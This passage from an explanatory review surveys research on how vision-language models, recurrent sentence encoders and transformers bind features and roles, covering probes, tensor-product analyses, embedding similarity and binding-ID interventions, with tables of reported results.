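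The indices also affect answers to questions about spatial relations, such as what color the object directly above another is. Five models improved when the researchers added an index estimated from the description task. But choosing which index to add requires knowing where the correct object is. The improvement shows that the models can use the index once they have it, and suggests that their errors often occur earlier, when identifying which object the question refers to. A position index doesn't record roles, such as which of two animals is chasing the other.

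### How the indices fail

Assouel and colleagues found that the indices were less distinct when objects shared features. They compared scenes in which every object had its own colour and shape with scenes that used every combination of a few colours and shapes. "Red" alone is enough to find the red square in the first kind of scene, but in the second the model has to match both colour and shape, and objects that share one of them compete for attention. Both retrieving an index for a named object and selecting the next one became less reliable.

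The 2025 version also tested whether better indices would reduce errors. At layer 18 of Qwen2-VL, the researchers replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with an average from scenes that had more varied objects and the missing object in the same position. The objects in these varied scenes shared no features when there were 9 of them, but some colours and shapes repeated when there were 16, because the researchers chose from only nine of each.

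| Scene | More varied objects | Few colours and shapes | Few colours and shapes, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 objects | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 objects | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement closed about half of the gap, so weak indices seem to cause many of the errors. However, the new vector also contained the missing object's location, which might improve accuracy even where the indices were sound. Repeating the replacement in the more varied 16-object scenes would help show how much of the gain comes from this location information. The rest of the gap must have another source, such as patch vectors that already mix objects or retrieval of features from the wrong patches.

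### Encoder, connector or retrieval?

A binding error has three possible origins. The encoder may omit the binding, the connector may lose it, or the language model may fail to retrieve it. Two kinds of experiment together can separate these explanations, provided that researchers apply them to the images the model gets wrong:

| Explanation | Probe on encoder's patch tokens | Probe after the connector | Giving the language model the correct index |
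|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder omits the binding | Fails | Fails | Does not help |
| Connector loses it | Succeeds | Fails | Does not help |
| Language model does not retrieve it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Helps, if the model had selected the wrong object |

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses linear probes in this way on charts to distinguish "perceptual" failures in the encoder from "extraction" failures in the language model. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies similar probes to diagrams and finds information that the models' answers don't reflect. Neither study focuses on the pairing of colours and shapes, and the DINOv2 results are for an encoder alone, so the case against the first explanation is still indirect.

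The connector changes the image vectors considerably. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that 40 to 60% of an image's nearest neighbours were different after this step. But neighbours can change without any information being lost. For example, multiplying one coordinate by ten can change which vectors are closest, and dividing it by ten restores the original. In a more relevant test, they tried to reconstruct the encoder's patch vectors from the connector's output and found that models did poorly on questions about areas where reconstruction was poor. Some errors may therefore begin in the connector, although the test doesn't isolate binding.

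*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that the image tokens inside the language model can support better results on perception tasks than the connector's output does. The language model receives the image only through the connector, so any information in those tokens about a particular image must have passed through it.

The evidence for a retrieval problem is the most direct. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL attends more to distractors that share a feature with the target than to those that share none. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 2,000 search scenes of 50 objects. One learned to answer directly, and the other to list each object's coordinates, shape and colour first. Both were nearly perfect with one target, but only the listing version still worked with more targets,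 even though extra targets should have made the task easier. Similarly, after training on counting with at most ten objects per picture, the direct version fell to 0% accuracy on larger numbers, while the listing version still counted well.

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that attending to objects one at a time can solve the binding problem. Listing the objects also reduced attention to distractors, which supports this explanation. However, the fine-tuning adjusted all of the model's weights, so the image encoder may have improved too. Repeating the experiment with the encoder and connector frozen would show whether their original output contained enough information for binding.

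## Does a single sentence vector keep who did what to whom?

A vision-language model can return to individual patches to determine which colour belongs to which shape. Systems that search or compare texts often store only one summary vector per sentence, so they can't return to the individual words. Such a system can distinguish "the dog chases the cat" from "the cat chases the dog" only if its vector records roles as well as words.

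Researchers first studied this question in recurrent encoders, the usual choice before transformers. Most of that work dates from 2018 and 2019 and doesn't show how well current encoders perform. But it includes a direct test for roles and an unusually complete account of how a network can store order in one vector.

### How a final state comes to stand for a sentence

A recurrent encoder updates a state vector at every word. In the simplest version, it multiplies the old state by a fixed number, say 0.5, and adds the vector of the new word. Let dog be (1, 0, 0), cat (0, 1, 0) and chases (0, 0, 1). After "dog chases cat", the network has halved dog twice, chases once and cat not at all, so the final state is (0.25, 1, 0.5). For "cat chases dog", it is (1, 0.25, 0.5). Anyone who knows the rule can read the word order from these numbers. If the network multiplied by 1 instead of 0.5, both states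 would be (1, 1, 1), a bag of words that doesn't record order.

Trained encoders use gates instead of a fixed number. At each word, the network computes a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state it keeps. The two common gated designs are the LSTM and the GRU. A bidirectional encoder runs one network from left to right and another from right to left, then joins their states. Its sentence vector can be the last state or, with max-pooling, the largest value that each coordinate reaches at any word.

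A state can record word order without recording roles. In "the cat is chased by the dog", the cat comes first but the dog does the chasing. The state also holds some information about the words "is" and "by", and a later stage has to combine this with the order of the nouns to determine who is chasing whom.

### Word order, but hardly any roles

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained encoders on seven tasks, such as translation, and used probes to test their sentence vectors for ten properties. In the word-order test, half of the sentences had two adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", and the probe had to identify which ones. People were right 98% of the time. A probe given only the average of the word vectors was right 50.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

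A bidirectional LSTM trained to translate English into French scored 62.3% with its last state and 73.7% with max-pooling. A simple baseline classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each sentence, without embeddings, scored 63.8%, because a swap often creates an unlikely pair. Of the encoders that used the last state, only the one trained to produce parse trees beat this baseline, with 78.6%.

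Training sometimes made the swaps harder to detect. With max-pooling, an LSTM with random weights scored 70.6%, but the same design scored 65.1% after training on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Preserving order apparently did little to help the encoder with this task.

Detecting a swap of adjacent words doesn't test roles, because the swap usually produces bad English. Asking whether the subject of the main clause is singular or plural comes somewhat closer, since the answer depends on which noun is the subject. But the average of word vectors scored 82.1% on this question. In 75.9% of the test sentences, the subject's grammatical number is also the most common one in the sentence, so counting singular and plural words often gives the right answer.

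Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested roles directly in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*. Their probe takes a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent, the one who does the action. The same event, such as a professor helping a student, can appear in an active sentence, a passive one or a relative clause, as in "the student that the professor helped was sleeping". All the nouns refer to people who could plausibly do any of the actions. The noun-verb combinations in the test never occurred in the probe's training data, so it can't rely on memorising that professors help.

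They compared an average of word vectors with four recurrent encoders. SDAE learned to reconstruct a sentence from a corrupted copy. The two versions of Skip-Thought learned to predict the sentences before and after a given one, and InferSent learned natural language inference. Chance is 50% in every column.

| | Both words present? | Noun before verb? | Noun is the agent? | Verb negated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
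| Average of word vectors | 97.1% | 55.0% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| SDAE | 79.8% | 92.9% | 63.7% | 99.0% |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 88.1% | 93.2% | 62.3% | 96.6% |
| Skip-Thought, two directions | 79.4% | 88.7% | 63.2% | 74.7% |
| InferSent | 70.1% | 86.4% | 50.1% | 97.2% |

The probe could recover word order from the recurrent encoders' vectors, but very little information about roles. InferSent is the clearest case, with 86.4% on order and 50.1% on roles. Its vectors therefore record more than which words are present, but in this test they were no better than a bag of words at showing who helped whom.

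Negation was much easier, even though the researchers sometimes put adverbs between "not" and the verb. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the encoders link a negation to the next verb, which only requires reading from left to right. This may also explain why the two-directional Skip-Thought scored lower, since half of its vector comes from a network that reads from right to left and reaches the verb before the "not".

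The low role scores don't prove that the sentence vectors lacked role information. The probe had one hidden layer and only 4,000 training examples, while each vector had 2,400 numbers. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept the probe simple to test what is easy to extract. A stronger probe with more examples might recover roles by combining word order with the grammatical words.

### Replacing an encoder with a sum

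A probe tests for one property at a time. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) instead tried to describe a recurrent network's whole encoding. They tested whether the network's vectors are close to Smolensky's tensor products, in which each item is a filler bound to a role.

They started with GRU networks that read a sequence of one to six digits into a single vector of 60 numbers, from which a second network, the decoder, had to write out the same sequence. The analysis has three steps:

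1. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every digit. If roles are positions from the left, the sequence 5, 2, 4 has 5 in the first role, 2 in the second and 4 in the third.
2. Learn a vector *f* for each digit, a vector *r* for each role, and a matrix *M*, so that the formula below comes as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors.
3. Give the decoder the result of the formula instead of the encoder's vector, without retraining it, and count how often it still produces the right output. This share is the *substitution accuracy*.

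The formula for a sequence *S* is

*v*(*S*) = *M* · flatten(Σᵢ *r*ᵢ ⊗ *f*ᵢ)

where "flatten" writes the table of products as one long vector, and *M* converts it to the length of the encoder's vector.

High substitution accuracy is stronger evidence than a successful probe. The decoder was trained only on the original encoder's vectors, so if it works equally well with the sums, the sums contain everything it needs in a form it already uses.

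McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes and also trained networks on tasks other than copying. The network writes the digits backwards in the reversal task, in ascending order in the sorting task, and alternately from the left and right ends in the interleaving task. The table gives the substitution accuracy for networks that read and write in one direction.

| Role scheme | Roles of the digits in 3116 | Copy | Reverse | Sort | Interleave |
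|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Position from the right | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Both positions | (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 0) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Neighbouring digits | start and 1, 3 and 1, 1 and 6, 1 and end | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Place in a tree | L, RLL, RLR, RR | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
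| Bag of words | the same for all | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

For copying, the sum with both positions is an almost perfect substitute for the encoder. Sequences of up to six digits have 21 possible pairs of positions, so the sum needs at most 210 distinct digit-role products to describe about 1.1 million possible sequences. A plain recurrent network had thus learned something very close to a tensor product code, although its design did not require one.

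The task determined which code a trained network learned. Sorting only requires knowing which digits occur and how often, so a bag of words did nearly as well as any other scheme on that task. In the toy network above, a word's role is its distance from the end of the sentence, because each later word halves its contribution to the vector. The trained networks were not limited to this scheme. They favoured positions counted from the left for copying and from the right for reversal, matching the order in which the decoder had to write the digits.

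In experiments that combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did. Networks with tree-shaped decoders used roles based on places in the tree. None of the schemes McCoy and colleagues considered fitted the networks with bidirectional decoders. These networks may use some other code, or may never have learned a reliable one. Networks with both a bidirectional encoder and a bidirectional decoder reached an accuracy of only 0.83 on the copying task.

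### The same method on real sentences

McCoy and colleagues then fitted sums to four encoders trained on natural sentences: InferSent, Skip-Thought, and two models that combine words in the order given by a parse tree, a sentiment model from Stanford and an inference model called SPINN. A bag of words fitted these encoders almost as well as most of the structured schemes did. For InferSent, the error as a fraction of the error on random vectors was 0.19 with a bag of words and 0.16 with tree positions, the best scheme.

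To test whether this difference matters in practice, they trained classifiers on the original sentence vectors and then gave them the sums. The role scheme had no marked effect on how often a classifier gave the same answer for the sum as for the original vector in sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, but it sometimes did in natural language inference. There, the answers agreed in 76% of cases for SPINN when the sum used tree positions, compared with 58% for a bag of words, and in 67% compared with 49% for the sentiment model. Some decisions therefore depend on structure in those two encoders, even though it accounts for a small part of the vector.

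Analogies between sentences gave a similar result. Consider the equation

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know"

If roles are positions from the left, both sides reduce to "now" in the third position, and the equation holds. If roles are positions from the right, adding "now" changes the role of every other word, and the equation fails. McCoy and colleagues built sets of analogies that should hold only under particular schemes and measured the distance between the two sides as a fraction of the average distance between vectors. For all four encoders, the distance was smallest for the analogies based on combined left and right positions (0.24 to 0.44) and largest for those based on a bag of words (0.34 to 0.56). If the vectors were true bags of words, the distance for the bag-of-words analogies would have been zero.

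McCoy and colleagues conclude that the encoders represent structure only weakly, and that the bag-of-words part of their vectors largely masks it. They suggest that the training tasks are responsible, as they were for the network that only had to sort digits. Other researchers had already built a model that ignores word order and still does well on the inference data used to train InferSent and SPINN.

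However, a good average fit doesn't show how much information about roles is missing. In ordinary text, changing the words changes a sentence vector far more than swapping two of them, and exact reversals are rare. A bag of words can therefore have a low average error even if it misses a small part of the vector that always identifies the agent. In CLIP's vectors for two-object scenes, for example, a bag of features explained most of the variation, but a probe could still recover the pairings.

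### Learning the roles instead of guessing them

McCoy and colleagues' method can only find a code if the researchers have already thought of its role scheme. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removes this limitation with an analysis network called ROLE. The network reads the sentence and learns to assign each word one of 50 roles so that the sum of products fits the encoder's vector as closely as possible.

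They applied it to SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network has to translate "jump opposite left", for example, into "turn left, turn left, jump". A GRU with a state of 100 numbers translated 98.5% of new commands correctly. The best role scheme designed by people, which was based on neighbouring words, had a substitution accuracy of 44%, while the learned roles reached 94.8%. These learned roles could be blended, so a word could have several at once. When the researchers limited each word to one role and refitted the sums, accuracy was still 92.4%.

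Soulos and colleagues interpreted the roles. One role occurs only with the word "and", and another only in commands that contain "after", so the decoder can use them to determine how the command is built. Most of the others encode a word's position within its part of the command. For instance, the last word before "after" has a different role from the last word of the whole command. This helps the decoder, because "twice" and "thrice" come at the end of a part. The researchers used these patterns to write explicit rules, which predicted the learned roles for 98.7% of unseen commands.

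The researchers then edited the encoder's vectors. To change "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the product for "opposite" in its role and added the product for "around" in the same role. If this changed the roles of other words, they updated those products too. The decoder usually carried out the new command correctly, even after a series of such replacements. This shows that the decoder uses the structure the analysis found, and it is the same kind of evidence as the edits to position indices in vision-language models.

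The SCAN experiment shows that one vector can hold a command with two parts, each with its own action, direction and number of repetitions. This structure is richer than a row of digits, but SCAN's vocabulary is tiny and its grammar has no exceptions. SCAN also has no agents or patients, because every command addresses the same listener.

Soulos and colleagues also applied ROLE to the same four sentence encoders. The table shows for both papers how much lower the error is with roles than with a bag of words. I computed the percentages from the papers' published errors.

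| | Tree positions (McCoy and colleagues) | Learned roles (Soulos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 16% lower | 7% lower |
| Skip-Thought | 7% lower | 5% higher |
| Sentiment model | 37% lower | 41% lower |
| SPINN | 28% lower | 21% lower |

Soulos and colleagues conclude that these results give no evidence of compositional structure in the sentence vectors. That seems right for Skip-Thought and nearly right for InferSent, but too strong for the two tree-based models, where roles reduce the error considerably. A scheme with many roles can reproduce a bag of words by giving every role the same vector, so its best possible fit is never worse than the bag of words. The 5% increase in error for Skip-Thought must therefore come from the fitting procedure or from overfitting, so differences of a few percent in either direction mean little.

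### Averaging the tokens of a transformer

Many current text encoders are transformers that average their final token vectors. Averaging can lose roles, just as it lost the colours of the square and the circle. If self-attention adds a "chaser" vector to the token for dog and a "chased" vector to the token for cat, the average is the same as when the cat chases the dog. The average keeps the roles only if the network marks "chaser" differently on dog than on cat, as it does when it multiplies fillers by roles.

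There is some evidence of structure in a transformer's summary vector. Soulos and colleagues cite work that applied the earlier method, with hand-chosen roles, to the [CLS] vector of BERT, a widely used language encoder. Roles based on a word's position in the parse tree fitted the vector better than roles based on its position from the left or right. But a word's position in a parse tree is not the same as its role in an event. "The dog" is the subject of both "the dog chases the cat" and "the dog is chased by the cat", but the dog does the chasing only in the first.

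Another approach compares a model's similarity scores with human judgements. *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2025) compares transformers with semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into an explicit structure, on a sentence-similarity dataset designed to be challenging. Pairs that share words but differ in roles are especially useful here. People may judge "the dog chases the cat" to be closer to "the hound pursues the kitten" than to "the cat chases the dog", but a bag of words represents the first and last sentences identically.

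A weak correlation with human ratings would show that the model's similarity score doesn't reflect role changes in the way human ratings do. The vectors could still encode the roles, because the score reduces hundreds of differences between two vectors to one number. Human ratings also depend on the instructions. Raters asked to compare topics, for example, could rate "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" as very similar even though the roles are swapped.

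### Rebuilding sentence vectors from concepts

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* tests how far sentence vectors are sums of simpler parts. It uses 2,458 requests from a dialogue collection, such as "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" Each request has three or four labels, which for this one are location, theatre name and genre. The labels occur in 90 combinations, and the study averages the vectors of all sentences with the same combination.

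The study then leaves out one combination, estimates a vector for each concept from the other 89, and adds up the relevant concept vectors to predict the average for the missing combination. The table gives the cosine similarity between prediction and target, and how often the target is among the five vectors closest to the prediction. For comparison, the study repeats the procedure with the labels shuffled among sentences.

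| Encoder | Similarity | Similarity, shuffled | In the top five | In the top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT, a transformer that averages tokens | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2, averaged tokens | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Addition thus predicts a good deal about unseen combinations of topics. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports a related result for phrases, with simple addition coming close to the best model it fitted. Neither result is evidence about roles. A request for a train from Leeds to York has the same set of labels as a request for one from York to Leeds, and averaging over many sentences removes most of the differences between individual sentences.

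SBERT's layer-by-layer scores also suggest that this test requires little beyond word content. The target was in the top five 59% of the time both at layer 0, which holds the input vectors before any self-attention, and at the last layer. The best layer reached 66%.

Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, tested 16 encoders against criteria based on set operations. SBERT met the criteria more consistently than encoders built from newer large language models. One criterion concerns the content two sentences share. If one sentence mentions a walk, a park and photographs, and another mentions a walk, a park and flowers, a sentence about just a walk in the park should be at least as similar to each of them as they are to each other. A bag-of-words vector with one coordinate per item meets this criterion, since the two longer sentences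 have a cosine similarity of 0.67 with each other and 0.82 with the shorter one. An encoder can therefore do well on this criterion without representing roles.

### What a high similarity can hide

"The dog chases the cat" and its reverse share every word, so almost any encoder gives them similar vectors. As with the two coloured scenes, a small difference can still be fully recoverable. Let *m* be the average of the two vectors and *d* half their difference, so that the vectors are *m* + *d* and *m* − *d*. If they have the same length, their cosine similarity is

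(|*m*|² − |*d*|²) / (|*m*|² + |*d*|²)

With |*m*| = 10 and |*d*| = 1, this is 99/101, or 0.98. The large shared part *m* almost completely determines the result.

A linear probe can ignore *m* and measure only the component along *d*. Its accuracy then depends on how much other features of the sentence, such as tense or adjectives, move the vector along *d*. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages for the two kinds of sentence lie five standard deviations either side of the midpoint, and the probe is almost never wrong. If the standard deviation is 5, the probe is right only about 58% of the time. The cosine similarity of the original pair is 0.98 in both cases.

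In the experiments with concept labels, the predicted and actual [CLS] vectors from a BERT model with random weights had an average similarity of 0.988, and shuffling the labels left this figure almost unchanged. By that measure, the vectors barely differ from one another. Yet the correct target was among the five closest of the 90 vectors 44% of the time, compared with under 6% by chance. After two million training steps, this rate had risen only to 48%, although the study presents its similarity scores as evidence that additive structure emerges in training.

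*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) likewise argues that the cosine measure "need not apply" to such spaces. The measure still matters for systems that use it. A search engine that ranks sentences by cosine similarity may answer a query about a dog chasing a cat by placing a sentence about a cat chasing a dog above a true paraphrase, even if a probe could perfectly distinguish the query from the reversed sentence.

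We would learn more about pooled transformer embeddings by running Ettinger and colleagues' role test on them than by collecting more similarity scores, especially with enough examples to train a quadratic probe.

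## How do transformer language models keep entities and relations apart across tokens?

A transformer language model keeps a vector for every token and can attend to any of them when it predicts the next word. Unlike a system that stores one vector per sentence, it doesn't have to fit every role into a single vector. It can represent Alice and Bob in different vectors, but those vectors must still encode which city goes with which person.

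### How attention records a partner

Suppose the vectors for dog and cat contain (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the token for "chases" has four free coordinates. One attention head attends almost entirely to the chaser and copies that noun's two numbers into the first two free coordinates. Another head attends to the animal being chased and copies its numbers into the last two. The token for "chases" then holds (1, 0, 0, 1) in "the dog chases the cat" and (0, 1, 1, 0) in "the cat chases the dog". These four numbers are the entries of Smolensky's tensor product, with one block of coordinates for each role.

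Directing the attention is the difficult part. In "the cat is chased by the dog", a head that always attends to the noun before the verb copies the cat instead of the chaser. To find the chaser, the head needs attention weights that also depend on "is" and "by".

The type of model limits which tokens' vectors can hold information about a relation. In BERT, every token can attend to every other, but in most models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In such a model, the vector for "dog" in "the dog chases the cat" cannot record what the dog chases, because "cat" comes later. The vector for "cat" can record both who chases and who is chased.

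### Syntax trees in token vectors

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) provided the first strong evidence that token vectors encode whole syntax trees. Its probe tests whether distances between token vectors match distances in a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is one link from "was".

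If *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the vectors of two words, the probe computes

*d*(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)² = (*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))ᵀ(*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ))

The matrix *B* projects the vectors into a space where, after training, the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the tree. Squaring the distance makes it possible to match branching trees exactly. For example, if "chases" is at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "cat" at (0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from each noun to the verb and 2 between the nouns, as in the tree. A second probe uses the squared length of each word's projected vector to predict the word's depth in the tree.

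Hewitt and Manning trained the probes on hand-parsed sentences. They then linked the words of new sentences by the shortest predicted distances and counted how many of the true links this recovered.

| Representation | Links recovered |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next, without vectors | 48.9% |
| ELMo's input vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after a random recurrent layer | 59.8% |
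| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The probe scores low on the input vectors, so it cannot learn to parse from word identity alone. Adding a random recurrent layer raises the score a good deal, but the trained networks do much better. An untrained BERT would have been a closer comparison for BERT. The information also occupies few dimensions, since projecting the vectors to more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the score further.

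A companion article, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, illustrates why such trees could help a language model. After the sentence about the chef, a story is more likely to continue with the chef returning with ingredients than with the store having no food. The article also shows four examples in which the probe places a singular subject close to its verb even though several plural nouns come between them.

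But the distances don't show which noun has which role. In both "the dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog", each noun is one link from the verb and two links from the other noun, and the two nouns have the same depth. Both probes could therefore score perfectly on vectors that don't record which animal is chasing.

### Training on shuffled sentences

If language models rely on syntax, training them on scrambled text should make them much worse. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this with RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design. They trained one copy on books and Wikipedia, another on the same sentences with every word moved to a different place, and a third on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes even information about which words occur together.

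The first two rows of the table give accuracy after fine-tuning on text in normal order. MNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and PAWS is the task of deciding whether two sentences with many words in common are paraphrases. The next two rows come from probes trained on the frozen models. In the last row, the model itself chooses between a singular and a plural verb, so chance is 50%, and other nouns come between the verb and its subject.

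| | Natural text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1% | 82.6% | 71.9% |
| PAWS | 94.5% | 89.7% | 58.6% |
| Links in a syntax tree | 80.4% | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| Detecting swapped neighbours | 81.8% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Singular or plural verb | 91.2% | 59.0% | 65.4% |

On the benchmarks scored by accuracy, training on shuffled sentences lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that such models succeed mostly because they learn which words occur together. This conclusion is more about the benchmarks than about what ordinary training puts into the vectors, because the model trained on shuffled sentences could still learn to use word order during fine-tuning. The model did learn to use order, since accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks, including PAWS, when the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text as well.

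The last two rows show a large loss. On a second agreement test, the natural model scored 88.1% and the shuffled one 70.7%, though on a third they scored about the same, with large differences between training runs. The syntax probe is the least informative, since a model trained on random words did at least as well as one trained on shuffled sentences. Much of that probe's accuracy must come from what it learned itself. (This probe was more powerful than Hewitt and Manning's.)

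*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) helps explain the small losses on benchmarks. It reports that scrambling the input lowers accuracy on nearly all tasks, but that the drop is small or absent if a language model first guesses the original order. A model can restore "the boy kicked the ball" from its words because a ball can't kick a boy. As with yellow bananas, ordinary examples rarely require the information that binding adds. But a model can't restore "the dog chases the cat" this way, because the reverse is also plausible.

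### What the shuffled models still knew

In their reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) showed that the shuffled models retained information about order. They gave the models normal sentences and trained a linear classifier to tell from two token vectors which word came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the natural model, 71.8% for the shuffled one and 50.2% for a model trained without any position information.

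This result is less surprising than it seems, because both successful models receive each word's position as part of their input. The classifier may only be reading position information that is still present in the last layer. The reply's analysis of the shuffling is more convincing. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, and Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before this step, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces that neighbouring positions matter.

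Shuffling a short sentence also preserves some of its word order. If every word of "dogs chase cats" must move, the only possible results are "chase cats dogs" and "cats dogs chase", and each keeps one of the two original pairs of neighbours. Ravishankar and colleagues trained smaller models on text shuffled after the splitting step and still found traces of order, which they attribute to a link between sentence length and word choice. When they removed that link too, the relation between neighbouring positions disappeared.

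They also found that shuffled training lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on a group of tasks that depend heavily on context, compared with 1.8 on two others. The first group includes sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where "he" has to be Sid because Sid did the explaining. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) found that shuffling had only slight effects on word analogies and describes the proposed explanations as not yet widely validated.

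The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Training on shuffled text removes much of a model's sensitivity to word order, and popular benchmarks detect little of the loss. Neither result shows whether a normally trained model represents roles. Testing that requires sentences in which the words alone don't reveal which entity fills which role.

### Who did what to whom

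In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) used such sentences to test four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They started with 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author". One variant keeps the roles but changes the grammar ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), and another keeps the grammar but reverses the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"). They took a summary vector for each sentence from the [CLS] token in BERT and from the final full stop, which can attend to the whole sentence, in the other models.

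In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was more similar to the original than the passive sentence with the same meaning was. Averaging the tokens gave much the same result. People instead rated the passive sentence as more similar. The comparison shows that grammar and wording dominate the models' similarity score, since the passive sentence also adds "was" and "by". The roles may still be decodable, so the comparison does not show that they are missing.

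The second experiment tested whether a linear classifier could use the difference between two sentences' vectors to determine whether the same person was giving in both. Denning and colleagues wrote 50 sets of sentences about giving, each with 12 grammatical forms and both assignments of giver and recipient. One set includes "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". This variety prevents a classifier from relying on a simple rule, such as reversing the order of the nouns whenever "by" occurs. The classifier was tested on grammatical forms that were not in its training data.

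Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its scores for different pairs of grammatical forms ranged from 32% to 99.5%. Denning and colleagues take this as limited evidence of role information.

The choice of classifier may have contributed to the low scores. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if the man gives and −1 if the woman gives. The difference in this coordinate between two sentences is 0 if the roles match, and 2 or −2 if they don't. A linear classifier can separate 0 from 2 or from −2, but not from both at once. It can succeed only if the order of the sentences within each pair rules out one of the signs. A probe trained to identify the giver in a single sentence, like the one Ettinger and colleagues used on recurrent encoders, would avoid this problem.

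Attention weights gave a different result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues trained a similar classifier on the weights between the nouns and the verb. Several heads gave high accuracy, and the best reached 79%. In that head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most of the grammatical forms. People rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles about 70% of the time, though they were not asked directly about roles.

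Like the first head in the "chases" example, a head with this pattern finds the agent whatever the grammar, so it should copy some information about the giver into the verb's vector. But the researchers did not test whether a probe can recover the giver from that vector, or whether disabling the head changes BERT's predictions. They could examine attention only in BERT, because earlier words cannot attend to later ones in the other models.

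### A shared label for each pair

Interventions provide better evidence that a model uses a binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied LLaMA and Pythia models. In their main task, the text says, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. It must combine the pairing in the text with its knowledge that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok.

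Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks the members of each pair with a shared label, which they call a binding ID. The process has three steps:

1. The model adds one label to the vectors for Alice and France, and a different label to those for Bob and Thailand.
2. When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the label of Bob's token.
3. It finds the country with the matching label and gives its capital.

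In symbols, the vectors of an entity *e* and an attribute *a* in pair number *k* are

Γ_E(*e*, *k*) = *f*_E(*e*) + *b*_E(*k*)

Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = *f*_A(*a*) + *b*_A(*k*)

Here *f* stands for the content, such as Alice or France, and *b* for the label. Each label has one version for entities and another for attributes. The model has learned to match the two versions, so it can link Alice to France even though Alice's vector contains no information about France.

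To test this form, the researchers estimated the difference between the second and first labels, Δ = *b*_A(1) − *b*_A(0). They averaged the vectors of many countries in second place and subtracted the average for countries in first place. This cancels the content and leaves the labels. They then added Δ to the vector for France and subtracted it from the vector for Thailand:

*f*_A(France) + *b*_A(0) + Δ = *f*_A(France) + *b*_A(1)

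*f*_A(Thailand) + *b*_A(1) − Δ = *f*_A(Thailand) + *b*_A(0)

France now has the label that matches Bob, so the model should answer that Bob lives in Paris and Alice in Bangkok. Swapping the people's labels should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers. The table shows how often a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave the answer that was correct for the original text.

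| Change to the vectors | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries' labels swapped | 0% | 3% |
| People's labels swapped | 0% | 1% |
| Both swapped | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, countries | 98% | 100% |

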